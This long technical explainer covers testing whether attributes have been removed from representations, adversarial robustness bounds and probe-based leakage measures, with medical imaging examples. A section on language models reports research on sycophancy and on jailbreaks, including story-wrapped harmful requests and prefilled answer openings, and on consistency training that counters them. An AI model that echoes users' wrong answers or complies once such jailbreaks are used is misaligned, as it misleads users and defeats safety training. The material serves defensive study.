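In their work on medical notes, Friedrich and colleagues say that the representation must be frozen after training, so that the adversary can continue to train without a moving target. There is evidence that the information is gone only if the adversary still fails.

Their experiments show that the rule can separate good training procedures from bad ones. They replaced one private word in a sentence, such as a patient's name, with one of its N closest neighbours in a space of word vectors. The adversary had to tell whether a representation came from the original sentence or the altered one. When they trained everything together with gradient reversal, the adversary reached over 80% accuracy after 20 more passes on the frozen representation. They then alternated between training the adversary with the encoder frozen and training the encoder with the adversary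 frozen. With N up to 500, the adversary was still at chance after 50 more passes, even on its own training data, but with N = 1,000 it always did better than chance.

Continuing with the old adversary is a weaker test than starting again with several kinds of probe, because the old one may be stuck with weights that the encoder has learned to defeat. Given the results above, a hospital that wants to test its vectors for chest tubes should therefore:

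1. Freeze the encoder, including any step that adds random noise to the vectors.
2. Train new probes from random starting weights until their loss on separate validation data stops falling. At least one should be as flexible as the training adversary, and others should work differently, for example a linear classifier and a set of decision trees.
3. Use patients whose X-rays played no part in training the encoder, and keep all images of one patient on the same side of the split between training and test data.
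4. Report the most successful probe, with a margin of error that allows for having tried several.

It also helps to run the same probes on data with shuffled labels, which shows what score to expect from chance alone. If the vectors are going to other hospitals, the tester should train and test probes on patients from elsewhere too.

### Evidence from 2026

The experiments with tweets used an older kind of encoder, but later work has found the same pattern. Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026), in *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, trained a network to predict the age of mice from gene activity. They wanted the representation to contain no information about the animal's sex, the tissue, the measuring equipment or the study the sample came from, since a model that relies on such clues may fail on new data.

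To keep the adversary from lagging behind the encoder, they updated it five times in each training step and updated the encoder's defence against it only twice. The adversary's loss rose during training and then levelled off, which suggested that the removal had worked. Yet a logistic regression probe trained on the frozen representation could still recover a considerable amount about the attributes. Increasing the adversary's weight in steps from 0 to 50 lowered the probe's balanced accuracy in most cases, but not consistently and not to chance.

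The probe was a logistic regression, which is a linear classifier, while the adversary was a network with several layers. The probe was less flexible than the adversary, so its main advantage was probably that the representation had stopped changing. Paul and colleagues mention two other possible causes, an adversary with too little capacity and attributes correlated with age. The correlation could explain why some information must remain for the network to predict age well, but not why a linear probe recovered information that the adversary did not.

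Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, used a test close to the one above. They trained five new probes (a logistic regression, a set of decision trees and three neural networks) on data held back from the encoder and reported the highest AUROC. On two chest X-ray tasks, they compared adversarial training with two other removal methods, and none of the methods made the representation fully independent of the attribute. Their main chest X-ray results come from the normalizing-flow method that Balunović and colleagues developed, which lowered the best probe's AUROC for the patient's sex from 0.98 to between 0.62 and 0.64. On five tabular datasets, the same approach lowered the best probe's AUROC to between 0.52 and 0.58.

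Removal methods in 2026 can remove much of the information a probe can detect, but enough often remains to matter, and a training adversary's score is a poor measure of how much.

### What new probes can miss

If every new probe scores 50%, the hospital has much better evidence than a training adversary could give it, but each score is still only a lower bound on the optimal adversary's accuracy. Xu and colleagues use encrypted messages to show how far below that accuracy a probe can score. If each vector contained the patient's tube record in encrypted form, any practical probe would score about 50%, no matter how long it trained, while someone with the key could read every record. An encoder is unlikely to learn encryption by accident, but the example shows that failed probes can't rule out a leak, however many are tried.

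Probes also can't test for attributes that nobody has labelled. Song and Shmatikov trained networks to recognize gender using faces of only one race, so an adversary would have had no examples of different races to learn from. A probe still identified the race of new faces from the networks' vectors with 60.8–62.0% accuracy, almost the same as when the training faces included more than one race.

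A probe can also miss information because it has too little training data. The Dunedin images include 1,423 with a tube, and the hospital has to divide these among training the encoder, training the probes and testing the probes. A recipient with tens of thousands of labelled images could train the same kind of probe and find a pattern that the hospital's probe had too few examples to learn.

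## If a model is equally accurate on clean and attacked inputs, is the attack gone from its representation?

The attack may still be present in the representation. Equal accuracy means only that one task head makes the same number of mistakes on clean and attacked inputs. The representation can still show which inputs were attacked, and the mistakes can fall on different inputs. The mathematical result that researchers use to connect accuracy with representations says that, under a further condition, similar representations guarantee similar accuracy, but the converse does not hold.

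### The divergence bound

The result comes from research on domain adaptation, which studies models that learn from one kind of data and have to work on another. Bashivan and colleagues apply it to attacks by treating clean and attacked images as the two kinds of data. For any task head h,

attacked error ≤ clean error + ½d + c.

- The clean error and the attacked error are the shares of clean and attacked inputs that h gets wrong.
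- The divergence, d, measures how differently the clean and attacked representations are distributed. Take any two heads of the same type as h and mark the region of representation space where their answers differ. Some share of the clean representations falls in this region, and some share of the attacked ones. d is twice the largest difference between these shares that any pair of heads can produce, so it lies between 0 and 2.
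- The constant, c, is the clean error plus the attacked error of h*, the single head for which this sum is smallest. It is large if no head can do well on both kinds of input.

The proof combines three inequalities. If h is wrong about an attacked input, then either h* is also wrong or the two heads disagree. So the attacked error of h is at most the attacked error of h* plus the share of attacked inputs on which the heads disagree. By the definition of d, that share is at most ½d larger than the share of clean inputs on which they disagree. The heads can disagree on a clean input only if at least one of them is wrong, so the clean share is at most the sum of their clean errors.

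For example, if the clean error is 5%, ½d is 0.10 and c is 3%, the attacked error is at most 18%. To see what the errors imply about the divergence, rearrange the bound:

½d ≥ attacked error − clean error − c.

The representations must therefore differ if the attacked error exceeds the clean error by more than c. If the errors are equal, the right-hand side is −c, which is zero or negative, so every possible divergence satisfies the inequality.

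A discriminator is a classifier that tries to tell clean from attacked inputs by their representations. If the heads are flexible enough to mark any region, half the divergence, ½d, is the total variation distance between the clean and attacked representations. This distance equals 2BA* − 1, where BA* is the balanced accuracy of the best possible discriminator.

### A mark that the task head ignores

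Suppose a hospital's encoder turns each X-ray into two numbers, a score for pneumothorax and a mark that is 1 for attacked images and 0 for clean ones. The task head predicts pneumothorax when the score is positive and does not use the mark. If the attack does not affect the scores, the head might be right about 95% of clean images and 95% of attacked ones. But a discriminator that uses the mark can always tell attacked images from clean ones, so ½d is 1 for any family of heads that can use the mark. The bound still holds but is useless, because it allows 100% error on attacked images.

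The mark an attack leaves in the representation can start to cause errors when someone trains a new head. Suppose a clinic's training images include some that an attacker altered to hide a pneumothorax. Every attacked image in the training set comes from a patient with a pneumothorax, so the new head could learn to treat the mark as a sign of one. If someone later attacked images of healthy lungs, the new head might report a pneumothorax in all of them, even though the old head was equally accurate on attacked and clean images.

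In *Exploring Robust Features for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2023) deliberately built a network whose representation marks whether an image has been attacked. It splits each representation into features that should stay the same under attack, features that an attack can corrupt, and features that show whether the image is clean or attacked. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, a discriminator using the third set recognized 99.86% of attacked images and 100% of clean ones. The task head, which used only the stable features, correctly classified 83.5% of clean images and 58.0% of attacked ones.

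Wang and colleagues then used the mark to send every image that looked clean to an ordinary classifier. Clean accuracy rose to 96.2% and attacked accuracy stayed at 57.9%, so the gap grew from 26 points to 38. This was a good use of the mark, but it shows how much a new use of the same representation can change the comparison between clean and attacked accuracy.

An ordinary network's representation can also contain a trace of an attack that failed to change its answer. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) study networks that store more features than their vectors have dimensions. The features' directions must overlap, so an input that activates one feature also slightly activates others. An attack can exploit this by making many small changes that together push the representation toward the wrong class.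 For small artificial networks, Stevinson and colleagues calculated the best changes from the overlaps, and a standard attack found nearly the same ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 would be a perfect match). If the push is too weak to carry the representation across the boundary between two classes, accuracy stays the same, but a discriminator might still detect the push.

### Mistakes on different inputs

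Suppose a detector correctly diagnoses 90 of 100 X-rays, both before and after they are attacked. Its accuracy is the same whether or not the attack changed any diagnoses. If the detector gets the same ten images wrong both times, the attack has changed nothing that matters for the diagnosis. If it gets ten different images wrong after the attack, 20 patients receive a different diagnosis, since the detector now misses ten it had right and corrects the ten it had wrong.

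If accuracy is equal on clean inputs and under a perfect attack, the attack turned no right answer into a wrong one. The attacker can leave an image unchanged, so a perfect attack never corrects a wrong answer. This means no corrections can offset new errors. But many tests use attacks that are far from perfect, such as images altered to fool a different model.

Levi and colleagues tested one of their CIFAR-10 models on clean images and on images altered to fool another network. It classified 85.25% of the clean images and 84.30% of the altered ones correctly. Given only these figures, the share of images that switched between right and wrong could be anywhere from about 1% to 30%. Finding the actual share requires comparing the model's two answers for each image.

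### Swapped classes

Now suppose the representation is a single number, +1 for a pneumothorax and −1 for a healthy lung, with equally many X-rays of each. An attack flips the sign of every number, so the head's accuracy falls from 100% on clean images to 0% on attacked ones. But both sets of images are still half +1 and half −1, so even the best discriminator can only guess whether an image was attacked.

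The divergence here is zero, so the whole increase in error comes from c. Any head that is right about a clean +1 is wrong about an attacked +1, so every head's clean and attacked errors add up to 100%. Bashivan and colleagues correctly describe c as constant with respect to the head. But c depends on the encoder, so training an encoder to lower the divergence can also raise c.

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) proves that aligning two domains perfectly can make it impossible to classify both accurately, even when one classifier of the original inputs makes no errors in either. In its example, every classifier of the aligned data is wrong about each point in exactly one domain, so a lower error in one domain means a higher error in the other. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) makes a similar point with two representations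 that both reach the best possible value of the training objective but have very different errors on the new data.

In domain adaptation this is hard to fix, because the new data usually have no labels. A defender against attacks knows the correct class of every image they attack in training, so they can give the discriminator the class too. Among pneumothorax images, +1 then means clean and −1 means attacked, so the discriminator is always right.

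A discriminator that is given the class also allows a stronger guarantee. Within one class, a task head's correct answers can serve as guesses that the image is clean. The argument that bounded the parity gap then shows that the head's clean and attacked accuracies for that class differ by at most 2BA* − 1, where BA* now refers to the best discriminator for that class and the constant c is no longer needed. If the best discriminator reached only 55% in every class, no head could lose more than 10 points of accuracy to this attack. But even if clean and attacked representations had identical distributions within each class, the attack could still swap the representations of two images of the same class, and so move mistakes from one patient to another.

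### Training encoders to ignore attacks

In 2020 and 2021, several groups trained image classifiers to make clean and attacked representations indistinguishable. Bashivan and colleagues' method, Adversarial Feature Desensitization, uses a discriminator that receives each image's class. Levi and colleagues' method, Domain Invariant Adversarial Learning, uses a discriminator without class information and also trains the task head directly on attacked images.

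Hou, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Class-Aware Domain Adaptation for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, added a second output to the discriminator to predict the class of each attacked image, because a plain discriminator does not ensure that attacked images of the same class end up close together. Yin, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Push Stricter to Decide Better*, had the discriminator predict a single label that combines the image's class with whether it was attacked.

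The table gives results on CIFAR-10. PGD is the standard step-by-step attack. AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts an image as a failure if any of them succeeds. The groups used different networks, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence (Bashivan and colleagues) | 94.9% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
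| Discriminator for each class (Bashivan and colleagues) | 86.0% | 59.4% | 37.3% |
| Discriminator without classes (Levi and colleagues) | 85.3% | 58.4% | 53.8% |
| Discriminator that also names the class (Hou and colleagues) | 86.6% | 71.6% | not reported |
| Discriminator with combined labels (Yin and colleagues) | 86.5% | 55.2% | 52.1% |

All the defences helped a great deal, but none came close to equal accuracy on clean and attacked versions of these photographs. The discriminator accounted for only part of the benefit. When Levi and colleagues removed it from three versions of their method and kept the rest of the training, accuracy under PGD fell by 0.8 to 2.5 points.

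Yin and colleagues compared the two kinds of discriminator. Under AutoAttack, adding class information raised accuracy from 49.9% to 52.1% on CIFAR-10, and from 23.5% to 27.9% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. The example of swapped classes would lead us to expect this, but the comparison may not be fair. On CIFAR-100, their figures for the plain discriminator (60.77% on clean images, 27.87% under PGD and 23.51% under AutoAttack) are identical to those Levi and colleagues report for a smaller network. If Yin and colleagues copied those figures, some of the improvement could come from their larger network.

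### What they measured besides accuracy

Bashivan and colleagues did the most to test the theory itself. They used their discriminator's success to estimate the divergence, then compared it with the gap between clean and attacked error. The divergence and the gap rose together as the attack grew stronger. A discriminator trained on one attack at one strength also predicted the gap well for other attacks and strengths. This is good evidence that the divergence matters in practice, since the bound alone does not require the two to rise together.

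Their estimate isn't an upper limit on the divergence, though, because it came from the training adversary, which may lag behind the encoder.

They also measured how far each image's representation moved under attack, relative to its length. Representations moved less than in networks with other defences, both on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. This measure compares each image with its own attacked version, so unlike a discriminator it can detect two images exchanging representations. But it can miss a small change that is the same for every image. If an attack always changes one number in the representation from 0 to 0.01, the representation hardly moves, but a discriminator can use that number to distinguish attacked images from clean ones perfectly.

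Bashivan and colleagues tried training the encoder to keep this movement small. On MNIST, the network classified only around 80% of attacked images correctly, compared with 96% to 98% for their own method. It also did poorly against stronger attacks and attacks it had not seen in training. Requiring each pair of representations to match is a stricter goal than matching the distributions, but it worked less well as a training penalty.

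Levi and colleagues picked five features at random from the representation and compared their averages and standard deviations on clean and attacked images. The differences were close to zero for nearly all of them, and usually smaller than in a network trained on attacked images without a discriminator. But even if each feature has the same average and standard deviation in both groups, the features together can still reveal the attack. Suppose two features are each +1 or −1, equally often, and always have the same sign on clean images and opposite signs on attacked ones. Each feature has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, but their product identifies every attacked image, because it is +1 on clean images and −1 on attacked ones.

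Hou and colleagues came closest to equal accuracy, with 98.8% on clean MNIST digits and 98.1% under PGD. Their evidence that the representations also matched was a set of t-SNE plots for CIFAR-10, which place images with similar representations near each other in two dimensions. With their method, clean and attacked images formed similar, well-separated groups by class. This makes a complete swap of classes unlikely, but a trace of the attack confined to one of the hundreds of numbers in a representation would barely change the plot. Yin and colleagues used similar plots and measured how tightly each class clusters relative to its distance from other classes. Tight clusters help a task head, but they do not show that the trace of the attack is gone.

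### Matching outputs or matching activations

More recent experiments have compared language models' outputs with their internal activations. These experiments use ordinary text to manipulate the model, not tiny changes to pixels. A user might mention a wrong answer that they favour, and some models then agree with it (sycophancy). A user might also put a harmful request inside a story to get the model to comply (a jailbreak). The clean prompt is the same question or request without the added text.

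*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of training a model to ignore such additions. In output matching, the model first answers the clean prompt and then learns to give the same answer to the manipulated one. In activation matching, it learns to produce nearly the same internal activations on the manipulated prompt as on the clean one. This method matches activations at every layer, but only on the words at the end that both prompts share, because training on all positions was unstable.

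Output matching and activation matching reduced sycophancy about equally well. For one model, Gemma 3 4B, Irpan and colleagues also tracked how each method affected the other's target. Output matching moved the activations for clean and manipulated prompts further apart during training. Activation matching brought them closer together but hardly improved the match between the outputs. A model can therefore learn to resist a manipulation while the manipulation's effect on its activations grows.

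The changes that a manipulated prompt makes to the activations help cause the sycophantic answer. In an earlier test on Gemma 2 2B, Irpan and colleagues ran the model on a manipulated prompt but replaced its activations with those from the clean prompt. Replacing them at every layer and every position in the prompt raised the rate at which the model avoided sycophancy from 49% to 86%. Replacing them at a single layer raised it only to 65%, so the user's opinion seems to affect the answer through many layers.

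On jailbreaks, output matching was much more effective. The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, each averaged over two sets of test prompts. The harmless requests were chosen to look harmful.

| Training | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Activation matching | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| Output matching | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Both | 6.6% | 75.7% |

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to four targets: the output and three kinds of internal state. The internal states were the main activations that pass from layer to layer, the activations inside each layer's feed-forward network, and the attention weights, which determine how much each word draws on earlier words. Training to match any one of the internal states also improved the match on the other two, but training to match the output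 did not bring the internal states together in the same way.

Output matching still works by changing the main activations. When Gautam and colleagues blocked the change that training had made to these activations at a middle layer, training lost nearly all of its effect on the answers for all four methods. But output matching changed the activations in a different direction from the other three methods. So it alters how the model represents a manipulated prompt without making that representation resemble the clean prompt's.

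The best method for protecting a model depends on the manipulation. Matching attention weights was far more effective than matching outputs against sycophancy. Against attacks that supply the first words of a harmful answer, output matching reduced the success rate to zero, while the internal methods did not help. A language model processes text from left to right, so its activations for the request are the same whether or not the forced words follow. The internal methods therefore have nothing to correct in the text that the clean and attacked inputs share.

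These experiments measure distances between activations, but they don't test whether a new probe could tell manipulated prompts from clean ones. The growing distance under output matching makes it doubtful that the trace is gone, and a small distance under activation matching would not prove its absence. The matching also covers only the shared words, so the activations for the added text can still show that the text is there.

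### When equal accuracy is enough

A hospital that runs its own detector and shares only the diagnoses may not care whether the representation contains a trace of the attack. It needs correct diagnoses, and accuracy on attacked inputs measures how often it gets them. The hospital could even use a trace to raise an alarm. Equal accuracy is a sufficient test for this hospital if the encoder and head won't change and the test attacks resemble the ones it expects. It should still check each class separately, because higher accuracy on healthy lungs could offset lower accuracy on pneumothorax.

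If the hospital also needs each patient's diagnosis to stay the same, it should compare the model's answers on each image before and after the attack. If it releases the vectors for others to use, the accuracy of its own head is weak evidence of how accurate other heads will be. It then needs to freeze the encoder and train new discriminators, with and without class information, on fresh pairs of clean and attacked images.

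### Results hold only for the attacks tried

Ideally, attacked accuracy would be the share of inputs the model gets right under every permitted alteration. An actual attack tries only some of these alterations and can miss one that would cause a mistake. The measured accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the ideal figure, and a better attack can only lower that limit. A small gap between clean and attacked accuracy can mean either that the model is robust or that the attack was weak.

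Levi and colleagues tested a model on images made to fool another network, and it lost only one point of accuracy. But when the attacker could use the model's own gradients, accuracy fell from 85.3% to 58.4% under PGD and to 53.8% under AutoAttack. Attacks made for another model can also do more damage than that one-point loss if the two models are alike. In the artificial networks that Stevinson and colleagues studied, the share of attacks that transferred from one network to another rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' features became more similarly arranged.

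A model that withstands many attacks can still fail against another. Bashivan and colleagues argued that their method should work against unseen attacks because it lowers an upper bound on the attacked error, not just the error on particular images. They tested it with nine attacks at various strengths, and on CIFAR-10 it did better than both comparison defences against every attack except AutoAttack. At the standard strength, their model classified 59.4% of images correctly under PGD but only 37.3% under AutoAttack, so at least 22% of the test images were classified correctly under PGD and incorrectly under AutoAttack. Another defence, TRADES, was 6 points less accurate than theirs under PGD but 6 points more accurate under AutoAttack.

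The bound could not have prevented this, because d describes only the attacked images that someone made. A different attack produces different images, with a different divergence and c. Bashivan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee robustness to attacks they did not test.

Training against one manipulation can even make another more effective. Gautam and colleagues trained Gemma 3 27B to stay calm when a user repeatedly rejected its answers. Its average frustration score on a ten-point scale fell from 4.5 to 0.5, but the success rate of jailbreaks rose from 49% to 87%. The researchers suggest the model had learned to keep engaging under pressure, which is the wrong response when a user is pressing for something harmful.

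Attackers design their images to fool a particular encoder and head, so when a hospital releases its vectors, every clinic that trains a new head on them gives attackers a new target. Even if a discriminator test found no trace of the old attacks, it would have to be repeated with attacks on the new head.

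## Does loss detect what accuracy misses?

Loss often detects a leak that accuracy misses, because it depends on how confident a classifier is as well as on whether its answers are right. But a probe's loss is no better than its accuracy at proving that nothing has leaked. For some representations, no linear probe can achieve a lower loss than a guess that ignores the representation, even though a linear rule identifies the attribute with 90% accuracy.

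### Changes in confidence

A probe that estimates the probability of a chest tube normally predicts "tube" when the estimate is above 50%. Suppose a patient has a tube, and the probe's estimate rises from 5% without the patient's vector to 40% with it. The prediction is still "no tube", so accuracy doesn't change, but the cross-entropy loss for this patient falls from 3.00 to 0.92.

Loss therefore avoids much of the trouble that plain accuracy has with unequal groups. The edited vectors described earlier narrowed the tubes down to 2,846 images, half of which had a tube. The best possible plain accuracy was 92.6% with or without the vectors. The best possible loss is 0.103 with them and 0.264 without them, so the vectors remove about 60% of the uncertainty about the tube.

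Published results show the same contrast. In *A Variational Approach to Privacy and Fairness*, Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2020) tried to remove gender from the Adult census records. A random forest then guessed gender with 60–64% accuracy, below the 67% from a constant guess. Yet they estimated the mutual information between gender and the representation at 0.01 to 0.08. For two older methods, the accuracy was 79–95% and the estimate was 0.28 to 0.63. Their method clearly removed much more information about gender than the older ones, but accuracy alone would suggest that it removed all of it.

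### What a probe's loss can prove

A probe's loss gives a lower bound on the mutual information between the representation E and the attribute Z. Take all patients who share a vector e, and let p be the share of them with a tube and q the probability that the probe gives. The probe's average loss on these patients is

−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q).

This is the sum of two parts. The first is the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows p:

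−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from p:

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The divergence is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. Averaging over all vectors gives

probe's expected loss = H(Z | E) + average divergence ≥ H(Z | E).

Since I(E; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | E), it follows that

I(E; Z) ≥ H(Z) − probe's expected loss.

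If a probe for the chest tube has an expected loss of 0.200, the vectors must contain at least 0.264 − 0.200 = 0.064 nats of information about it. (A nat is the natural-log unit of information, about 1.44 bits.) If the loss is 0.264, the bound is zero and the true figure could be anything from 0 to 0.264, so a high loss can't prove that the vectors contain no information about the tube. The true figure exceeds the bound by the average divergence, which nobody can calculate without knowing the true probabilities.

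Gitiaux and Rangwala (2022) use this bound in *SoFaiR* to audit representations they trained by another method. They train five neural networks to predict the attribute and put the networks' average cross-entropy into the formula. The average gives a valid bound, but the best of the five networks would give a tighter one, as long as the tester picks it on separate data. Treating a lower bound as an estimate of the leak tends to make a representation look safer than it is.

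Small amounts of information can also allow large differences between groups. Gitiaux and Rangwala describe mutual information as an upper bound on the disparity of any classifier that uses the representation, but its numerical value can be smaller than the disparity. For example, if the encoder with two outputs gives one of them to 60% of one group and 40% of the other, a classifier can have a parity gap of 20 points. With groups of equal size, the mutual information is only 0.020 nats, and the best loss falls only from 0.693 to 0.673.

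A correct bound follows from Pinsker's inequality, a standard result that relates divergence to total variation distance. If a share π of people have the attribute, then

parity gap ≤ √( I(E; Z) / (2π(1 − π)) ).

For the chest tube, π is 0.074, so even 0.01 nats of mutual information would allow a parity gap of up to 27 points. The hospital would also need its true value to use this formula, and a probe can only give a lower bound.

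### Usable information and guardedness

The cross-entropy bound depends on the probe, so it is natural to ask for the best bound that any probe of a given kind could provide. Xu and colleagues define this quantity, which they call V-information or usable information, in four steps:

1. Choose a family V of models. Each model takes a vector, or no input at all, and returns a probability for every value of Z. For any set of probabilities that a model in the family can return, the family must also contain a model that returns them for everyone, so that an adversary is free to ignore the vector.
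2. Let H_V(Z) be the lowest expected loss that a model in V can achieve without the vector.
3. Let H_V(Z | E) be the lowest expected loss that a model in V can achieve with it.
4. The usable information is the difference, I_V(E → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | E).

The number in the earlier example is always 0 for patients without a tube and −1 or +1, equally often, for patients with one. It has no usable information for linear models, but for a family that can also square the number, the usable information is all of H(Z).

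Usable information is never negative, and it is zero when the representation and the attribute are independent. If V contains every constant prediction, usable information can't exceed the mutual information, and the two are equal if V contains every possible model. Computation on a vector can increase its usable information, as decrypting a message does, but can't increase its mutual information with the attribute. A hospital that shows its released vectors have no usable information for linear probes has therefore shown little about what recipients could learn by transforming the vectors first.

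Xu and colleagues also prove that a finite sample is enough to estimate usable information. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, an estimate from N cases is wrong by at most

4R + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ) / N),

where R measures how easily the family can fit random noise, and every log-probability lies between −B and B. This is a real advantage over mutual information, which is notoriously hard to estimate for long vectors. But the guarantee is too loose to certify small leaks. With B = 5, which allows probabilities down to 0.7%, and δ = 0.05, the second term alone is 0.24 for 10,000 cases, nearly the whole entropy of the chest tube. Reducing that term to 0.01 would take about six million cases.

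Ravfogel and colleagues use this quantity to define guardedness. A representation is ε-guarded against a family V if I_V(E → Z) is less than ε. Their accuracy-based version replaces the lowest losses with the highest accuracies.

The accuracy-based version is the one that gives the 4ε limit on how far a binary linear classifier's predictions can differ between two equally large groups (2ε for each of the two predictions). Suppose a classifier that predicts people's professions exceeded this limit. It would make one of its two predictions more often for one group, such as women, than for men, by more than 2ε. Someone could then guess "woman" whenever the classifier made that prediction and "man" otherwise, and would be right more than ½ + ε of the time. This guess uses the same linear boundary as the original classifier, so it is also a linear classifier, which contradicts the assumption of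 guardedness. If ε is 0.01, the rates of either prediction can differ by at most two percentage points.

### Right answers with a poor loss

Loss-based guardedness doesn't give the same protection, because a classifier can be accurate and still have a poor loss. Ravfogel and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that always gives the right answer a probability of ½ + Δ, for a tiny Δ. With Δ = 0.001 and equal groups, it classifies everyone correctly, but its loss is 0.691, compared with 0.693 for a blind guess.

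This example shows that one classifier's loss can mislead, but not that the lowest loss in a family of classifiers can. A linear classifier computes a score, the logarithm of the odds, and turns it into a probability. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 gives another linear classifier that makes the same decisions but gives each right answer a probability of 98.2%, for a loss of 0.018. Usable information depends on the lowest loss in the family, so measuring it would show that the attribute has leaked.

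Overconfidence causes the opposite problem, and is more likely with a large neural probe that has overfitted. Suppose a probe is right 60% of the time but always gives its answer a probability of 95%. Its loss is 1.23, much worse than a blind guess, and the cross-entropy bound is negative and therefore useless. If the tester shrinks the scores until the probe's confidence is 60%, the loss falls to 0.673, which is low enough to reveal the leak. Testers should therefore rescale the probe's scores on validation data before reporting loss.

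Rescaling doesn't always help. Suppose the groups are equally large and the representation is a single number x:

| Group | 90% of cases | 10% of cases | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z = 0 | x = 1 | x = −9 | 0 |
| Z = 1 | x = −1 | x = 9 | 0 |

Guessing Z = 0 when x is positive and Z = 1 otherwise is right for 90% of each group. Yet no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor, for cross-entropy or any other convex loss. A linear predictor's score is ax + b, which averages b in both groups because x averages zero in each. Because the loss is convex, its average over a group is at least the loss at the group's average score. The predictor's expected loss is therefore at least that of a constant score of b.

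The table shows what this means for cross-entropy, with scores that are positive when the predictor favours Z = 0:

| Score | Accuracy | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for everyone | 50% | 0.693 |
| 0.1x | 90% | 0.704 |
| x | 90% | 1.182 |

The 10% of cases with extreme values are far on the wrong side of the boundary. If a predictor is even slightly confident about the other 90%, its errors on the extreme cases are large enough to raise its total loss. The representation is perfectly guarded against linear models under the loss-based definition, but a downstream classifier that approves everyone with a positive x has a parity gap of 80 points.

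Measuring the accuracy of an ordinary linear probe may not solve the problem either, because the probe is usually trained to minimize a convex loss. With unlimited data, it would learn to ignore x. On a finite sample, it would learn a tiny slope whose sign depends on the sample, so its accuracy on new cases could be 90% or 10%. Its average accuracy over several training runs on different samples could therefore look like chance.

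A nonlinear probe doesn't have this problem. A decision tree with one split at zero is 90% accurate and has a loss of 0.325. A tree with three splits is always right, because each of the four values of x occurs in only one group. The failure comes from combining loss with a restricted family of probes, so a tester who relies on loss should include nonlinear probes.

Ravfogel and colleagues prove that loss-based guardedness protects binary predictions, but only against a family of linear models whose probabilities are always either δ or 1 − δ. For these models, every correct prediction has one fixed loss and every incorrect prediction has another, so average loss is accuracy on a different scale.

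### Counting the effort of extraction

Two probes can reach the same accuracy even if one needs far more data or a far more complicated rule. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, developed a measure that accounts for this difference. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the vectors, but only Alice has the labels. The description length is the number of bits Alice must send for Bob to recover all the labels. If both already had the same probe, she would need about as many bits as the probe's total cross-entropy loss in base 2. Since Bob doesn't have the probe, the description length also includes the bits needed to convey it to him.

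Voita and Titov calculate this cost in two ways. The variational code charges for the probe's weights directly, and charges less for weights that don't need to be precise. The online code never sends the weights:

1. Alice sends the labels for the first 0.1% of the data without any compression.
2. Alice and Bob each train the same probe on those labels.
3. She uses the probe to compress the next block of labels.
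4. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat, roughly doubling the amount of data each time.

If the pattern is easy to learn, the probe soon predicts well and the later blocks take few bits to encode. The online code is the easier of the two to calculate because it needs only an ordinary probe trained on increasing amounts of data. Both remain in use, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes them as the two standard methods for neural networks.

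Voita and Titov tested the measure on ELMo, a language model from 2018, using a probe with two hidden layers. One task was to predict each word's part of speech. The other was a control task from Hewitt and Liang, which gives every distinct word a random tag that stays the same wherever the word appears.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, parts of speech | Accuracy, random tags | Online code, parts of speech | Online code, random tags |
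|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173,000 bits | 302,000 bits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96,000 bits | 515,000 bits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115,000 bits | 717,000 bits |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real parts of speech, but the random tags' description length, the number of bits needed to send them, was about 75% greater. When Voita and Titov varied the probe's size and depth at this layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of ten settings, while their description length was always greater. Description length was also more stable across random seeds. Accuracy was higher at layer 1 than at layer 2 with one seed and lower with another, but the order of the description lengths stayed the same.

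They conclude that description length, not accuracy, gives the right result for layer 0. That makes sense if the question is which property the model represents in an orderly way, but for removal I think accuracy gives the right result.

Layer 0 gives each word a vector that doesn't depend on the rest of the sentence. The vector identifies the word, and the word determines its random tag, so the vector contains the information about the tag. An edit that made information about chest tubes as hard to extract as those tags would lengthen the code without removing any of that information.

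Description length is still useful to a hospital because it shows how much labelled data a recipient would need. If the online code becomes short only after 10,000 patients, a clinic with 200 tube records may learn little from the vectors, but a national registry could learn a lot.

### The power of a test

A hospital with a limited number of X-rays also needs to know which measure is more likely to reveal a small leak. Checking for a leak is a two-sample test, which decides whether vectors from patients with and without a tube have the same distribution. The test's power is its chance of detecting a real difference when its rate of false alarms is fixed, usually at 5%. A hospital that wants to release its vectors hopes to find no difference, and a test with low power is more likely to give that result even when a difference exists.

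*Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) analyses tests based on accuracy. Their power depends on how far the classifier's true accuracy is above 50% and on the number of test cases. If the true accuracy is 52%, for example, 80% power requires about 3,900 test cases. A more flexible classifier may be more accurate, but it needs more training data, which leaves fewer cases for the test.

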